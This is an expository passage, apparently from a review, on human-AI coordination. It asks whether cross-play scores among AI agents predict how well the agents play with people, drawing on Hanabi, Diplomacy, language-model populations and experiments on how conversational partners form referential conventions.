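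Human partners therefore differ in the conventions they use. The gaming website Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* page recommends discussing conventions before the game and warns that a game with mixed conventions is "doomed to fail". An agent that had learned perfect H-Group play would be a poor partner for someone who had learned Referential Sieve. Even H-Group players differ from each other. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the system as a collection of techniques that players combine according to their strength.

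### Learning a convention from a few examples

People can describe such a system to an agent in words, as Chirra and colleagues did with the H-Group's basic rules, but many conventions have no handbook. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, had agents learn from a small sample of what a group does. The agent trains in self-play as usual but also receives a bonus for agreeing with the sample. In effect, it maximises

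J(π) + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

where J(π) is the expected score of strategy π, the sum runs over the recorded situations s and the moves a that group members made in them, and λ is the weight of the bonus. The logarithm is highest when the agent is certain to make the recorded move. The sample can be small because the agent still learns how to play from self-play. The examples only have to tip training towards the right convention, as a single recorded A could in the three-move game.

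Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in three simulated tasks. In the first, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Twenty recorded moves, two from each driver in an existing group, were enough to train a newcomer to fit in with that group. An agent that only imitated the same 20 moves drove badly.

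In the second task, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send a listener one of 20 symbols. Giving each landmark its own symbol allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 languages, and separately trained partners could not understand each other. A new speaker could learn the group's language by imitation alone, since it only had to copy three symbols. A new listener also had to learn how to move, and needed both imitation and self-play.

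The third task shows most clearly how cross-play can mislead. Two agents could gather plants for 1 point each, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Hunting alone earned nothing, so self-play agents learned to gather plants and never to hunt together. Agents from separate runs would therefore score about the same in cross-play as in self-play, but none could cooperate with a hunter. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards to produce hunters. With a moderate number of examples from these hunters, new agents often learned to hunt under the original rewards, and earned more than ordinary self-play agents did with their own training partners.

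The existing groups in all three tasks were trained programs that had already settled on a convention. The method assumes that partners have stable conventions and respond well to each other. A group of people may include beginners, careless players and players who follow a different convention, so a sample of 20 moves could easily be misleading.

### Human play as an anchor in Diplomacy

One test with people used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players need temporary allies to make progress. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. A player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equally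 good players average 14.3 percent.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the seven-player game, a single DORA scored 11.0 percent among six copies of an agent built on human games, while a single copy of that agent scored only 1.1 percent among six DORAs. Each agent had learned a way of playing that worked poorly among copies of the other.

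DORA's cross-play scores were poor too. A DORA agent from one training run scored 7.5 percent among six from another run, and an agent from the second run scored 3.2 percent among six from the first. A developer who required good cross-play would have rejected DORA without consulting any people. The result supports using cross-play to rule agents out, but it doesn't show how to find a better one.

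To build a better one, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tied self-play to human play. They first trained a network to imitate human games. Each player in training then maximised

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected score of strategy π, τ is the imitation of human play, D measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets the penalty for departing. The value of λ varied during training, so that some simulated players kept close to human habits and others mainly chased points. The finished agent, Diplodocus, used a small λ for its own moves but expected the other players to be more conventional.

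Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | How it used human games | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | Self-play tied to human play | 27% ± 4 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | The same, with a looser tie for some simulated players | 26% ± 4 |
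| **BRBot** | Trained to do well against imitations of people | 23% ± 4 |
| **DORA** | Not at all | 13% ± 3 |

The margins are one standard error. The gap between either version of Diplodocus and BRBot could be due to chance, but the gap between them and DORA is probably real. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Human data clearly helped, but Diplomacy rewards both outplaying people and cooperating with them, and the scores don't separate the two.

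Training an agent on human play first does not ensure that it keeps human conventions during self-play. One agent trained this way drifted away from human habits as training went on and became worse at predicting people's moves.

Before the tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues had also tested the agents in a pool of programs. Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13, so the agents ranked in the same order against programs as they later did against people. But most of the programs in the pool had learned from human games. That they could stand in for people fits the view that conventions have to come from people, either directly or through other agents.

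### Conventions among language models

Groups of machines can also develop conventions of their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran populations of 24 agents, all based on the same language model. Randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and were not told about the wider population. With all four models tested, which dated from 2023 and 2024, the whole population eventually used the same letter.

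The rules treat all letters alike, but some won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Part of this bias appeared only after agents interacted. In a version with just the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not a statistically significant preference. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, the agent chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time.

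A developer who tested such agents one at a time would have missed the bias. Testing them together would show excellent coordination, but a person joining the group would have no reason to expect M. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model. A single person who kept using the other letter might therefore convert one population of 48 and have no lasting effect on another.

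### Habits that follow from the task

None of this shows that most human habits are arbitrary. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the agents overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and many people would probably do the same. If the same option stands out to people and agents, or if they face the same constraints, they can reach the same convention without copying each other.

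Hanabi offers some evidence of this. *Basic Principles*, a guide to Referential Sieve, tells players to hint only at cards that will be useful and never to discard a card the team can't replace. The H-Group has both rules too. *level 2*, from the same guide, includes the finesse, and as in the H-Group's version, the player responds by playing their leftmost unhinted card. The systems differ on a related move that uses a card that already has a hint, where the H-Group starts from the left and Referential Sieve from the right. The similarities may partly be borrowed, since both systems come from the same online community. But Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, recalls that casual players at a summer maths camp already had some version of the finesse, along with the cruder rule that a hint means "play all".

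Players can deduce part of the finesse. Once Bob knows that Alice's hint means "play this", he can work out that somebody has the red 3, and since he can't see it in anyone else's hand, it must be in his own. He can't deduce from the rules which of his five cards it is. He has some reason to choose the newest, because the others have had the least time to hint at it, but a group could agree on another card. An agent could therefore deduce most of a human convention and still play the wrong card.

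Shared perception is harder to separate from learning. Aharon and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions that researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, who had to try to choose the same answer as a stranger. The models agreed with each other about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less often on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to favour central options and miss cultural cues. Asking them for the answer most culturally relevant to people closed the gap. However, the study measured agreement within each group, so the models could match people's rate of agreement while choosing different answers. The models also learned from human writing, and may have picked up their sense of what stands out to people from it.

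Researchers therefore have to measure how much of human play is arbitrary separately for each task. In two-player Hanabi, the level 1 off-belief agents of the previous section, which use no conventions, score only about two and a half points less than the players in the H-Group games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. The true difference may be smaller, because the lowest score in those games is 13, which suggests that the worst games are missing. But a clash of conventions can lose far more points than conventions add. Level 4 off-belief agents score seven points less with a bot that imitates people than with each other, though some of that loss must come from the bot's own mistakes.

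## The case that people build conventions with each partner

An agent that meets the same partner more than once can learn that partner's convention. Suppose an agent in the three-move game starts with C, the move that always earns 1, and then copies its partner's last move. Over six rounds with a person who always plays A, it earns 1 in the first round and 2 in each of the other five, for a total of 11. An agent that always plays C earns 6.

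Cross-play between such agents doesn't distinguish copiers from C-players, however many rounds it lasts. Two copiers both start with C, keep copying each other's C, and earn 1 a round, as two C-players do. A copier does better than a C-player only when its partner has a habit to copy.

Copying also fails if both partners do it. If the person starts with A and copies too, the two swap moves every round and never earn more than 1. One of them has to propose a convention and the other has to accept it. For decades, psychologists have studied how people do this in conversation, and the third position is based mainly on their experiments.

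The philosopher Donald Davidson held an extreme version of this position. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes his distinction between the "prior theory" about word meanings that speakers bring to a conversation and the "passing theory" they reach with a particular partner. Davidson thought communication succeeds because of passing theories, and concluded that "there is no such thing as a language". Even on a milder view, an agent that plays the same way with everyone has only a prior theory, and a cross-play score measures how well one prior theory fits another.

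### How partners agree on a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had eight pairs of Stanford students arrange tangrams, the abstract silhouettes described in the first section. The partners sat with an opaque screen between them, and each had cards showing the same 12 figures. One partner, the director, had cards in the target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put the second set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, and the experimenters put both sets in new random orders before each new round. All six rounds took about 25 minutes, and the error rate was 2 percent.

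Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Over the same rounds, the number of turns they took to describe a figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out", and by the fourth round was saying "the ice skater". Another director called the same figure a ballerina. Either name would have worked, so the names were conventions, but nobody had them before the session.

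Neither an easier task nor repetition alone explains why the descriptions became shorter. Each card a pair places leaves fewer figures to confuse, and in the first round directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. In the last round they used only 0.4 fewer, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. By then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could answer, and shortened them less when talking to a tape recorder.

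Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe the process as a cycle. The director presents a description, x. The matcher can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. Otherwise the partners have three ways to change it:

- The speaker can repair it, giving a corrected version x′.
- Either partner can expand it to x + y, as when a matcher asks whether a man with a book is "kind of standing up".
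- The matcher can replace it with a different description, z.

The partners judge each new version in the same way until both accept one. In one case, a director described a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's description in the next round.

Psychologists call this give and take grounding. (It has nothing to do with the "grounded policy" of off-belief learning.) Most of the work takes place in the first round, as these percentages of figure placements show:

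| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher accepts the first description at once** | 18 | 55 | 75 | 84 |
| **Matcher asks for more detail** | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| **Matcher adds a detail and asks for confirmation** | 37 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| **Matcher proposes a replacement** | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A director could avoid many of these exchanges by giving a complete description at the start. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think people don't do this because they try to minimise the work of both partners together, rather than just their own. A director who is short of time, or doesn't know how the matcher sees a figure, can offer a rough description and let the matcher point out what is missing. An agent that can't ask or answer such questions forces its partner to get everything right the first time. A human partner may make up for this with extra effort, so a score that counts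 only correctly placed figures would miss much of the problem.

The tangram task probably exaggerates how much people have to negotiate, since experimenters choose the figures because they have no settled names. In a pilot experiment with pictures of six common animals, many directors used names already conventional in their community, such as "the zebra" or "the bear", from the start.

### Keeping and breaking a pact

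Once partners have agreed on a description, they tend to keep it even when a simpler one would do. *The positive side of a negative reference* gives an example from experiments that Brennan and Clark published in 1996. Speakers who had called a couch "the old couch" tended to keep calling it that when it was the only couch in question. A partner who knows the history isn't confused, but an agent that interprets each description from the present scene alone might take "old" to imply that there is also a new couch, and look for it.

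However, Ibarra and Tanenhaus found that partners shift to new descriptions when the context suggests a different way of seeing an object. A good partner therefore has to remember the agreed description and notice when it no longer fits.

People outside a conversation have trouble understanding its pacts even if they hear all of it. Schober and Clark (1989) found that matchers, who could talk with the director, were better at identifying figures than overhearers who listened to the same conversations. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the matchers' ability to establish shared meanings with the director. An overhearer who doesn't see the "ice skater" in a figure can't ask which way the skater is facing, and the director moves on once the matcher is satisfied.

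An agent that learns from records of human play is in a position similar to an overhearer's. It can learn what other pairs agreed on, but it took no part in those agreements, and its next partner may make different ones. The comparison has limits, because overhearers still understand a good deal, and records could also teach an agent how people reach agreements.

Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested what happens when a speaker drops an agreed term. Each participant first worked with a confederate, someone secretly helping the experimenters, and they settled on a name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the confederate or a new speaker asked for the object by that name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe". Participants looked at the object and touched it equally quickly whoever used the old name. When they heard a new name, they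 were slower to look at the object if the confederate was speaking than if the new speaker was.

"The silver pipe" describes the object equally well whichever speaker says it, so the words alone can't explain the delay. Metzing and Brennan conclude that listeners expect a speaker to keep using an agreed name unless the speaker means something different. An agent that varies its wording for style could therefore slow its partner down. A test that pairs each person with the agent for a single exchange would miss this effect, because the two wouldn't have agreed on any names yet.

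### Changing partners

If a convention belongs to a particular pair, people should stop relying on it with someone else. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) tested this by replacing the listener after six rounds with someone new to the task. According to Hawkins and colleagues, speakers went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. Only about 2.3 percent of descriptions in the whole experiment led to misunderstandings, so speakers must have adjusted before the short descriptions could fail.

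An unpublished experiment by Stellmann and Brennan also reunited the original partners. In *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, Horton and Brennan (2016) describe what one group of four people called the same figure. After four rounds, A and B were calling it "the bell bottomed jumper", while C and D, in another room, were calling it "the anchor". The experimenters then swapped partners between the two pairs.

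A suggested to D that the figure looked like "maybe a person jumping in the air", or perhaps a candle, instead of just using the short name. D accepted neither, and they eventually agreed on "anchor", the name D had used with C. In the other room, B and C needed 27 turns to agree on "bell-bottom anchor". All four people knew the figure well by then, but they still had to work out a name with each new partner. When the original pairs reunited after four more rounds, A and B immediately returned to the man in bell bottoms, and C and D to the anchor.

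A had just spent four rounds calling the figure an anchor, so if people only remembered the latest name for an object, A would have used "anchor" with B as well. A seems to have remembered both names and which partner each one went with.

### Four explanations

Psychologists disagree about how people build conventions with each partner, and what a machine partner would need depends on which explanation is right. Clark and Marshall, in *Reference Diaries*, assume that speakers normally make sure their listeners share certain knowledge with them. They propose that people avoid an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs by keeping something like a diary of occasions when the speaker, the listener and the object were openly present together. One such occasion is enough for both partners to treat a name as shared. On this view, a machine needs a record of what it has agreed with each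 partner.

Pickering and Garrod think a much simpler process is usually enough. Hearing a word makes it easier to say, so partners come to use the same words without trying. Horton and Brennan quote them as saying that "normal conversation does not routinely require modeling the interlocutor's mind". On this view, people work out their full common ground mainly when a conversation has gone wrong. If this is right, a machine that readily repeats its partner's words should get most of the benefit, and people should pick up its words in return.

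Keysar and colleagues argue that people start from their own point of view and take their partner's into account later, if at all. This does little harm when the partners are similar and in the same situation. If so, the prospects for machines coordinating with people are worse, because what seems obvious to a machine may not be obvious to a person. This view also gives a reason to distrust cross-play, because two copies of an agent are as similar as partners can be and could do well together without being able to understand someone different. In the tangram game in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people and pairs of language models both did better than mixed pairs, as this view would predict.

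The fourth explanation, by Barr (2004), doesn't require common knowledge. In Barr's account and others like it, each member of a group keeps one set of beliefs about what words mean, revises it after every encounter, and uses it with everybody. Such groups can settle on a shared language even though nobody tracks who knows what. A machine would need only a running tally of which words have worked. Computer simulations of this kind resemble the letter game that Ashery and colleagues ran with language models.

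The change of partner separates these explanations:

| Explanation | What a machine partner needs | What a speaker should do with a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Common ground** | A record of agreements with each partner | Describe the figure more fully again |
| **Priming** | A tendency to reuse recent words | Use the latest short name |
| **Egocentric processing** | A similar point of view to the person's | Use the name that seems obvious, and correct it if it fails |
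| **Simple updating** | One tally of what has worked | Use the name that has worked most often |

Speakers generally did what the first row predicts. The delay that Metzing and Brennan found also counts against pure priming, because under that account a recently heard name should have interfered with "the silver pipe" no matter which speaker used that phrase.

The other side also has some evidence. *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents* reviews experiments on how quickly listeners take account of who is speaking. When a speaker stops using an agreed name, listeners seem to respond to the words first and to the speaker's identity only afterwards. Horton and Brennan suggest as a compromise that people store a simple record of the partner along with a name and retrieve both through ordinary memory, so they needn't reason about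 the partner's mind every time.

For designing machines, whether a partner-specific record exists matters more than the order in which people process these cues. An agent can store that one user says "anchor" and another says "bell bottoms" without having a theory of other minds.

### From pacts to community conventions

If people started from nothing with every new partner, no group would ever develop a common language. Barr's account has the opposite difficulty, since people who used the same beliefs with everyone would have no private names. Hawkins and colleagues propose a model that allows for both. A speaker has beliefs about each partner, and also beliefs about the community from which the partners come:

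P(Θ, φ₁, …, φ_K | D) ∝ P(Θ) · ∏ₖ P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Dₖ | φₖ)

φₖ is what words mean to partner k, Θ describes what they tend to mean in the community, and Dₖ is what the speaker has observed of partner k. D is all the observations together, and ∏ₖ multiplies the terms for the K partners. P(Θ) is what the speaker believes about the community before observing any partner. P(φₖ | Θ) is the probability that a member of such a community uses words as φₖ describes, and P(Dₖ | φₖ) is the probability of observing Dₖ if partner k uses them that way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Evidence from one partner changes the speaker's beliefs about that partner a great deal and about the community somewhat less. The speaker then starts with the next partner from the updated beliefs about the community.

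Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that people call a certain figure either "anchor" or "candle". In one kind of community 80 percent of people favour "anchor", and in the other 20 percent do. A newcomer considers both kinds equally likely. Each person uses the name they favour 90 percent of the time.

The newcomer's first partner says "anchor" once. The probability that this partner favours "anchor" rises from 50 to 90 percent. An "anchor" community would produce the observation with probability

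0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and a "candle" community with probability 0.26. Since the newcomer considered them equally likely, the probability of an "anchor" community is now 74 percent. A stranger from the same community therefore favours "anchor" with probability

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644

or about 64 percent. One word has taught the newcomer much about the partner and a little about everyone else.

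We can compare this newcomer with two simpler learners. One assumes that everybody favours the same name, and the other keeps separate beliefs about each partner with no connection between them. Suppose every partner they meet says "anchor" six times. The table gives the probability, in percent, that each learner assigns to "anchor" as the favourite name:

| Learner | For a partner it knows | For a stranger, after one partner | After two partners | After three partners |
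|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One set of beliefs for everybody** | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| **Separate beliefs for each partner** | over 99 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Hierarchical** | over 99 | 68 | 76 | 79 |

More time with the first partner would never raise the hierarchical learner's estimate of the chance that a stranger will say "anchor" above 68 percent, because that partner might be unusual. Hearing "anchor" once from each of three people would raise the estimate to about 78 percent, so the learner finds out more about strangers from several partners than from long practice with one.

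If the second partner says "candle" once, the hierarchical learner's belief that this partner favours "anchor" falls from 68 to 19 percent, while its belief about the first partner stays above 99 percent. The learner with one set of beliefs would need to hear "candle" six times to return to even odds, and would by then have lost the name it used with the first partner. Only learners that distinguish between partners could return to "the bell bottomed jumper" as A and B did.

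To explain why descriptions become shorter, the model adds a rule for choosing what to say. A speaker tends to choose the description u with the highest value of

U(u) = (1 − w) · log L(u) − w · c(u)

where L(u) is the chance that the listener picks the right object, c(u) is the cost of saying u, and w is the weight of the cost. Let w be 0.05 and the cost be the number of words. A six-word description that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a value of −0.35. The single word "anchor" is better only if its chance of success is above about 73 percent.

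If we take the hierarchical learner's beliefs as these chances, the speaker says "anchor" to its old partner but gives the first stranger the longer description. After two partners have both said "anchor", the learner predicts that 76 percent of strangers will favour the name, so the speaker uses the short name with the next stranger, treating the pact as a community convention.

Hawkins and colleagues cite some evidence of this pattern in people. In an experiment by Fay and others, groups of eight played a drawing game in which each person partnered with everyone else in turn. People started afresh with each new partner at first, but over time their first drawings for a new partner came to resemble those they had settled on with earlier ones. The experiment had only four groups. Hawkins and colleagues tested the model in a larger online experiment of their own.

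The model also makes the second and third positions seem less opposed. The conventions people bring to a first meeting come partly from agreements with earlier partners, and they make the next agreement easier to reach. An agent that has learned human conventions would have a good starting point, but it would still need to adjust to a partner who differs from the average.

Of the training methods described earlier, Fictitious Co-Play comes closest to this. But its training partners have fixed strategies, so the agents never learn to negotiate with a partner who is also adjusting to them.

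### Testing over repeated games

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, examined whether Hanabi agents that cooperate well with strangers can also improve with them. They measured this by adaptation regret, which in simplified form is

Regret = Σₜ [ J* − Jₜ ]

where J* is the score of the best possible response to a partner and Jₜ is the agent's score at point t of its practice with that partner. An agent has low regret if it starts well or if it improves quickly.

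Off-belief agents did well with each other but poorly with agents from self-play methods, and needed millions of samples to adapt to those agents. A million samples is more than 10,000 games even if each sample is a single move, since a two-player game has fewer than 100 moves. Agents trained by independent Q-learning usually adapted just as quickly, though this is a basic method in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. Training for high cross-play therefore gave the off-belief agents a better start with similar agents, but usually no advantage in adapting to different ones.

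The agents' slow adaptation is now mainly of historical interest. Nekoei and colleagues note that none of the methods included a way to learn to adapt quickly, and the agents improved only through further training. The settings that controlled the variety of training data and the size of each update made a large difference. Agents built on language models can use what happened earlier in a conversation without retraining, because it remains in their input, though they may not use it as people do.

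Most tests would not show whether partners build conventions together. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the board game club members played with each bot only once, so their scores describe first meetings. Human proxies may not solve this problem either. Dizdarević and colleagues cite a call for research on rapid adaptation, but the proxies in their Hanabi challenge keep the same strategy throughout the test.

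A test based on the tangram experiments would have an agent play several games with one person, then several with another, and then return to the first. Scores should be recorded for each game, because a session average would hide the changes. If the agent had a fixed strategy, only the person could adapt. An agent that used the same beliefs with everybody might improve with the first partner and then do badly with the second. One with separate beliefs for each partner would have to start over with the second. The best result would be a good start with the second partner, rapid improvement, and no loss of understanding when the first partner returns.

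Some improvement would come from practice at the task or from the person's efforts alone. Experimenters could isolate the effect of a shared history by comparing each pair with a new pairing of an equally experienced person and agent. Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison after the fact, by matching descriptions from two pairs at the same stage.

The choice of task limits what such a test can show. Tangram partners can ask each other what they mean, but Hanabi players can communicate only through their moves, which leaves them less room to form conventions within a game. Repeated play also matters less for an agent that will meet each person only once and briefly. Its score in a first game with people is the right measure, because being able to learn their habits by the fourth game would give it no advantage.

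## Hanabi: do rankings among AI partners match rankings with people?

Hanabi offers the most direct check on whether cross-play predicts performance with people, because researchers have tested some agents both with other agents and with people. Few of these tests involved live people. Several recent studies instead use bots that imitate human players. This allows far more comparisons, but their value depends on how good the imitation is.

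### Early tests with people

In the first test, which Hu and colleagues ran with the board game club in 2020, the bot that did better in cross-play also did better with people. Paired with people, this Other-Play bot scored higher than the self-play bot on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. If the bots had been equally good partners, a result at least this favourable to Other-Play would have had a probability of about 0.004.

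But there were only two bots, so chance alone would have ranked them correctly half the time. The cross-play scores were also a poor guide to the size of the gap between them, which was about one point when they played with machines and 6.6 points when they played with people. Even the better human-bot team lost all three lives in 45 percent of its games.

A year later, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 adults play three games with an Other-Play bot and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, 2021). The participants did not know which bot was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular because it was designed for unfamiliar partners. But the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), and participants clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question. According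 to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found Other-Play unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

SmartBot had no published cross-play score at the time. When the same group measured it a few years later, SmartBot averaged 10.4 points with a mixed pool of agents, and Other-Play averaged 16.4. A developer with only those two scores would have chosen Other-Play and expected a much better partner, but people would have liked it less and probably scored no better with it.

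Differences in conventions may explain the preference. SmartBot's rules include some that people commonly use, while Other-Play agents have their own convention of using number hints to mean "play this card". According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), the partner often plays such a card without knowing its colour. If a person hints at a 3 just to share information, the bot may therefore play it immediately. Siu and colleagues did not test whether this was what bothered their participants.

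They did find that scores rose from the first set of games to the second, probably because people were learning. The board game club played a single game with each bot, so its scores may understate what either team could have reached with practice.

Siu and colleagues also collected published results for earlier two-player bots, four of which had played with people:

| Bot | Type | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
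|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| **Self-play bot of the 2020 test** | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| **Implicature AI** | Rule-based | 18.9 | – | about 15 |
| **Intentional AI** | Rule-based | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The two rule-based bots are based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. Intentional AI scored nearly nine points less than Other-Play in cross-play but less than one point less with people. The comparison is rough, because each team used its own pool of partners and its own participants, and the tests of the rule-based bots involved hundreds of people rather than 20. But these differences in procedure alone seem unlikely to explain why the gap was so much smaller with people.

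### Eight agents and 241 people

In 2025 Siu and colleagues returned to the question with more agents and 241 participants. They collected 20 Hanabi agents that anyone could download and had each one play 125 games with every other. For the human study they chose eight that differed as widely as possible on their measures. Agents trained on human games were missing, because their developers had not released them. The eight agents had these average scores among machines:

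| Agent | How it works | With copies of itself | With other seeds | In the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | Trained with shuffled colours | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| **Any-Play** | Trained with a reward for varied play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| **Off-belief, level 2** | Assumes a partner who relies only on stated facts | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | Repeats that reasoning twice more | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
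| **Off-belief, level 1** | Relies only on stated facts | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| **SmartBot** | Hand-written rules | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| **HolmesBot** | Hand-written rules | 20.7 | – | 6.2 |
| **RandomBot** | Any legal move | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

The first of each participant's four games with an agent was practice. Points mattered to the participants, because they earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of four games they said how far they agreed with statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing". Siu and colleagues added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35, and then calculated how closely various measures of the agents matched the ratings:

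| Measure | Correlation with the rating, all agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Score in self-play** | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| **Score with other seeds** | – | 0.234 |
| **Score in the mixed pool** | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| **Score with people** | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| **Variety of the agent's moves** | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| **How far each move depends on the partner's last one** | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| **How often it discards a card it knows would fit** | −0.447 | −0.200 |
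| **How often it plays a card it knows won't fit** | 0.332 | 0.058 |

The score in the mixed pool (the inter-algorithm cross-play score) appears to predict people's ratings fairly well only when RandomBot is included. Without RandomBot, the correlation is 0.047, and a value at least that far from zero would turn up by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.344). RandomBot had both the lowest score in the pool and the lowest rating from people, so it sits far from the other agents in one corner of the graph. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a line from RandomBot to the other agents will slope upwards even if those agents show no trend among themselves.

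In the last row of the table, people seem to give higher ratings to agents that more often play cards they know won't fit. RandomBot creates this misleading pattern because its games end so quickly that it rarely has enough information to make this mistake. HolmesBot's games are short too. When Siu and colleagues left out both bots, the correlation became negative (−0.155), as one would expect.

An agent's score with other seeds had a correlation of 0.234 with people's ratings, higher than the 0.203 for its score with people. Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score with other AI agents predicts how someone will rate it better than its score with humans does. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the two correlations cover different sets of agents. Hand-written bots have no seeds, so the first covers only the five trained agents, while the second covers seven. The scores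 with other seeds are also averages over many games, while each score with people comes from one participant's three games, so the luck of the deal affects it a lot.

### Low correlations and few agents

All these correlations look weak, but part of the weakness comes from the way Siu and colleagues calculated them. They compared an agent's average score among machines with the rating that each individual gave it. People disagreed widely about the same agent, and no property of the agent could predict that disagreement. For any measure that is the same for everyone who plays with an agent,

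r(people) = η · r(agents)

where r(people) is the correlation with individual ratings, r(agents) is the correlation with the agents' average ratings, and η is the spread of those averages divided by the spread of all the individual ratings. A measure that put the agents' averages exactly on a straight line would still have a correlation of only η.

Siu and colleagues do not report η, but it must be at least about 0.33, because the best measure in the table reached 0.332 without RandomBot. Dividing each measure's correlation by 0.33 gives the highest correlation with average ratings that the data allow. That maximum is about 0.5 for self-play scores, which would make them moderately useful for choosing between agents. It is 0.14 for mixed-pool scores, so disagreement among people can't explain why those scores predicted ratings so poorly.

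The small number of agents is harder to correct for. More participants would make each agent's average rating more precise, but there would still be only seven agents apart from RandomBot. Three of them are levels of off-belief learning and two are hand-written, so they are hardly a random sample of ways to play Hanabi. The p-values account for chance differences between people but not for the choice of agents, so the results could be different with seven other agents.

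The Other-Play agent's high score may partly reflect the makeup of the pool, since at least five of its partners there used the same base algorithm as it did. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that another pool could have produced a higher or lower correlation. They did not look for one that worked better, since choosing a pool for its results would have been cherry-picking.

### Ratings and scores

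Teamwork ratings record people's opinions of an agent, whereas cross-play was meant to predict scores. Siu and colleagues do not list each agent's scores with people, but a chart in their appendix shows that the Other-Play and Any-Play agents scored lower with people than the off-belief agents did. The order was reversed in the mixed pool.

This gives six comparisons, each between one of the three off-belief agents and one of the other two. Ranking the agents by their scores with the mixed pool gets all six wrong. Ranking them by their scores with other seeds gets four right. Both errors involve the level 1 agent, which has the lowest such score of the five trained agents but was a better partner for people than either Other-Play or Any-Play. Many participants had never played Hanabi before, and an agent that takes hints literally may suit people who don't know any conventions yet. Experienced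 players might have ranked the agents differently.

People also gave the off-belief agents some of the highest teamwork ratings, and gave the Other-Play and Any-Play agents low ones. Ratings and scores agreed here, but they didn't in 2021, when people clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play even though the two had similar scores. In 2025, the two bots received similar ratings. The 2025 participants seldom compared them directly, which may explain some of the change from 2021.

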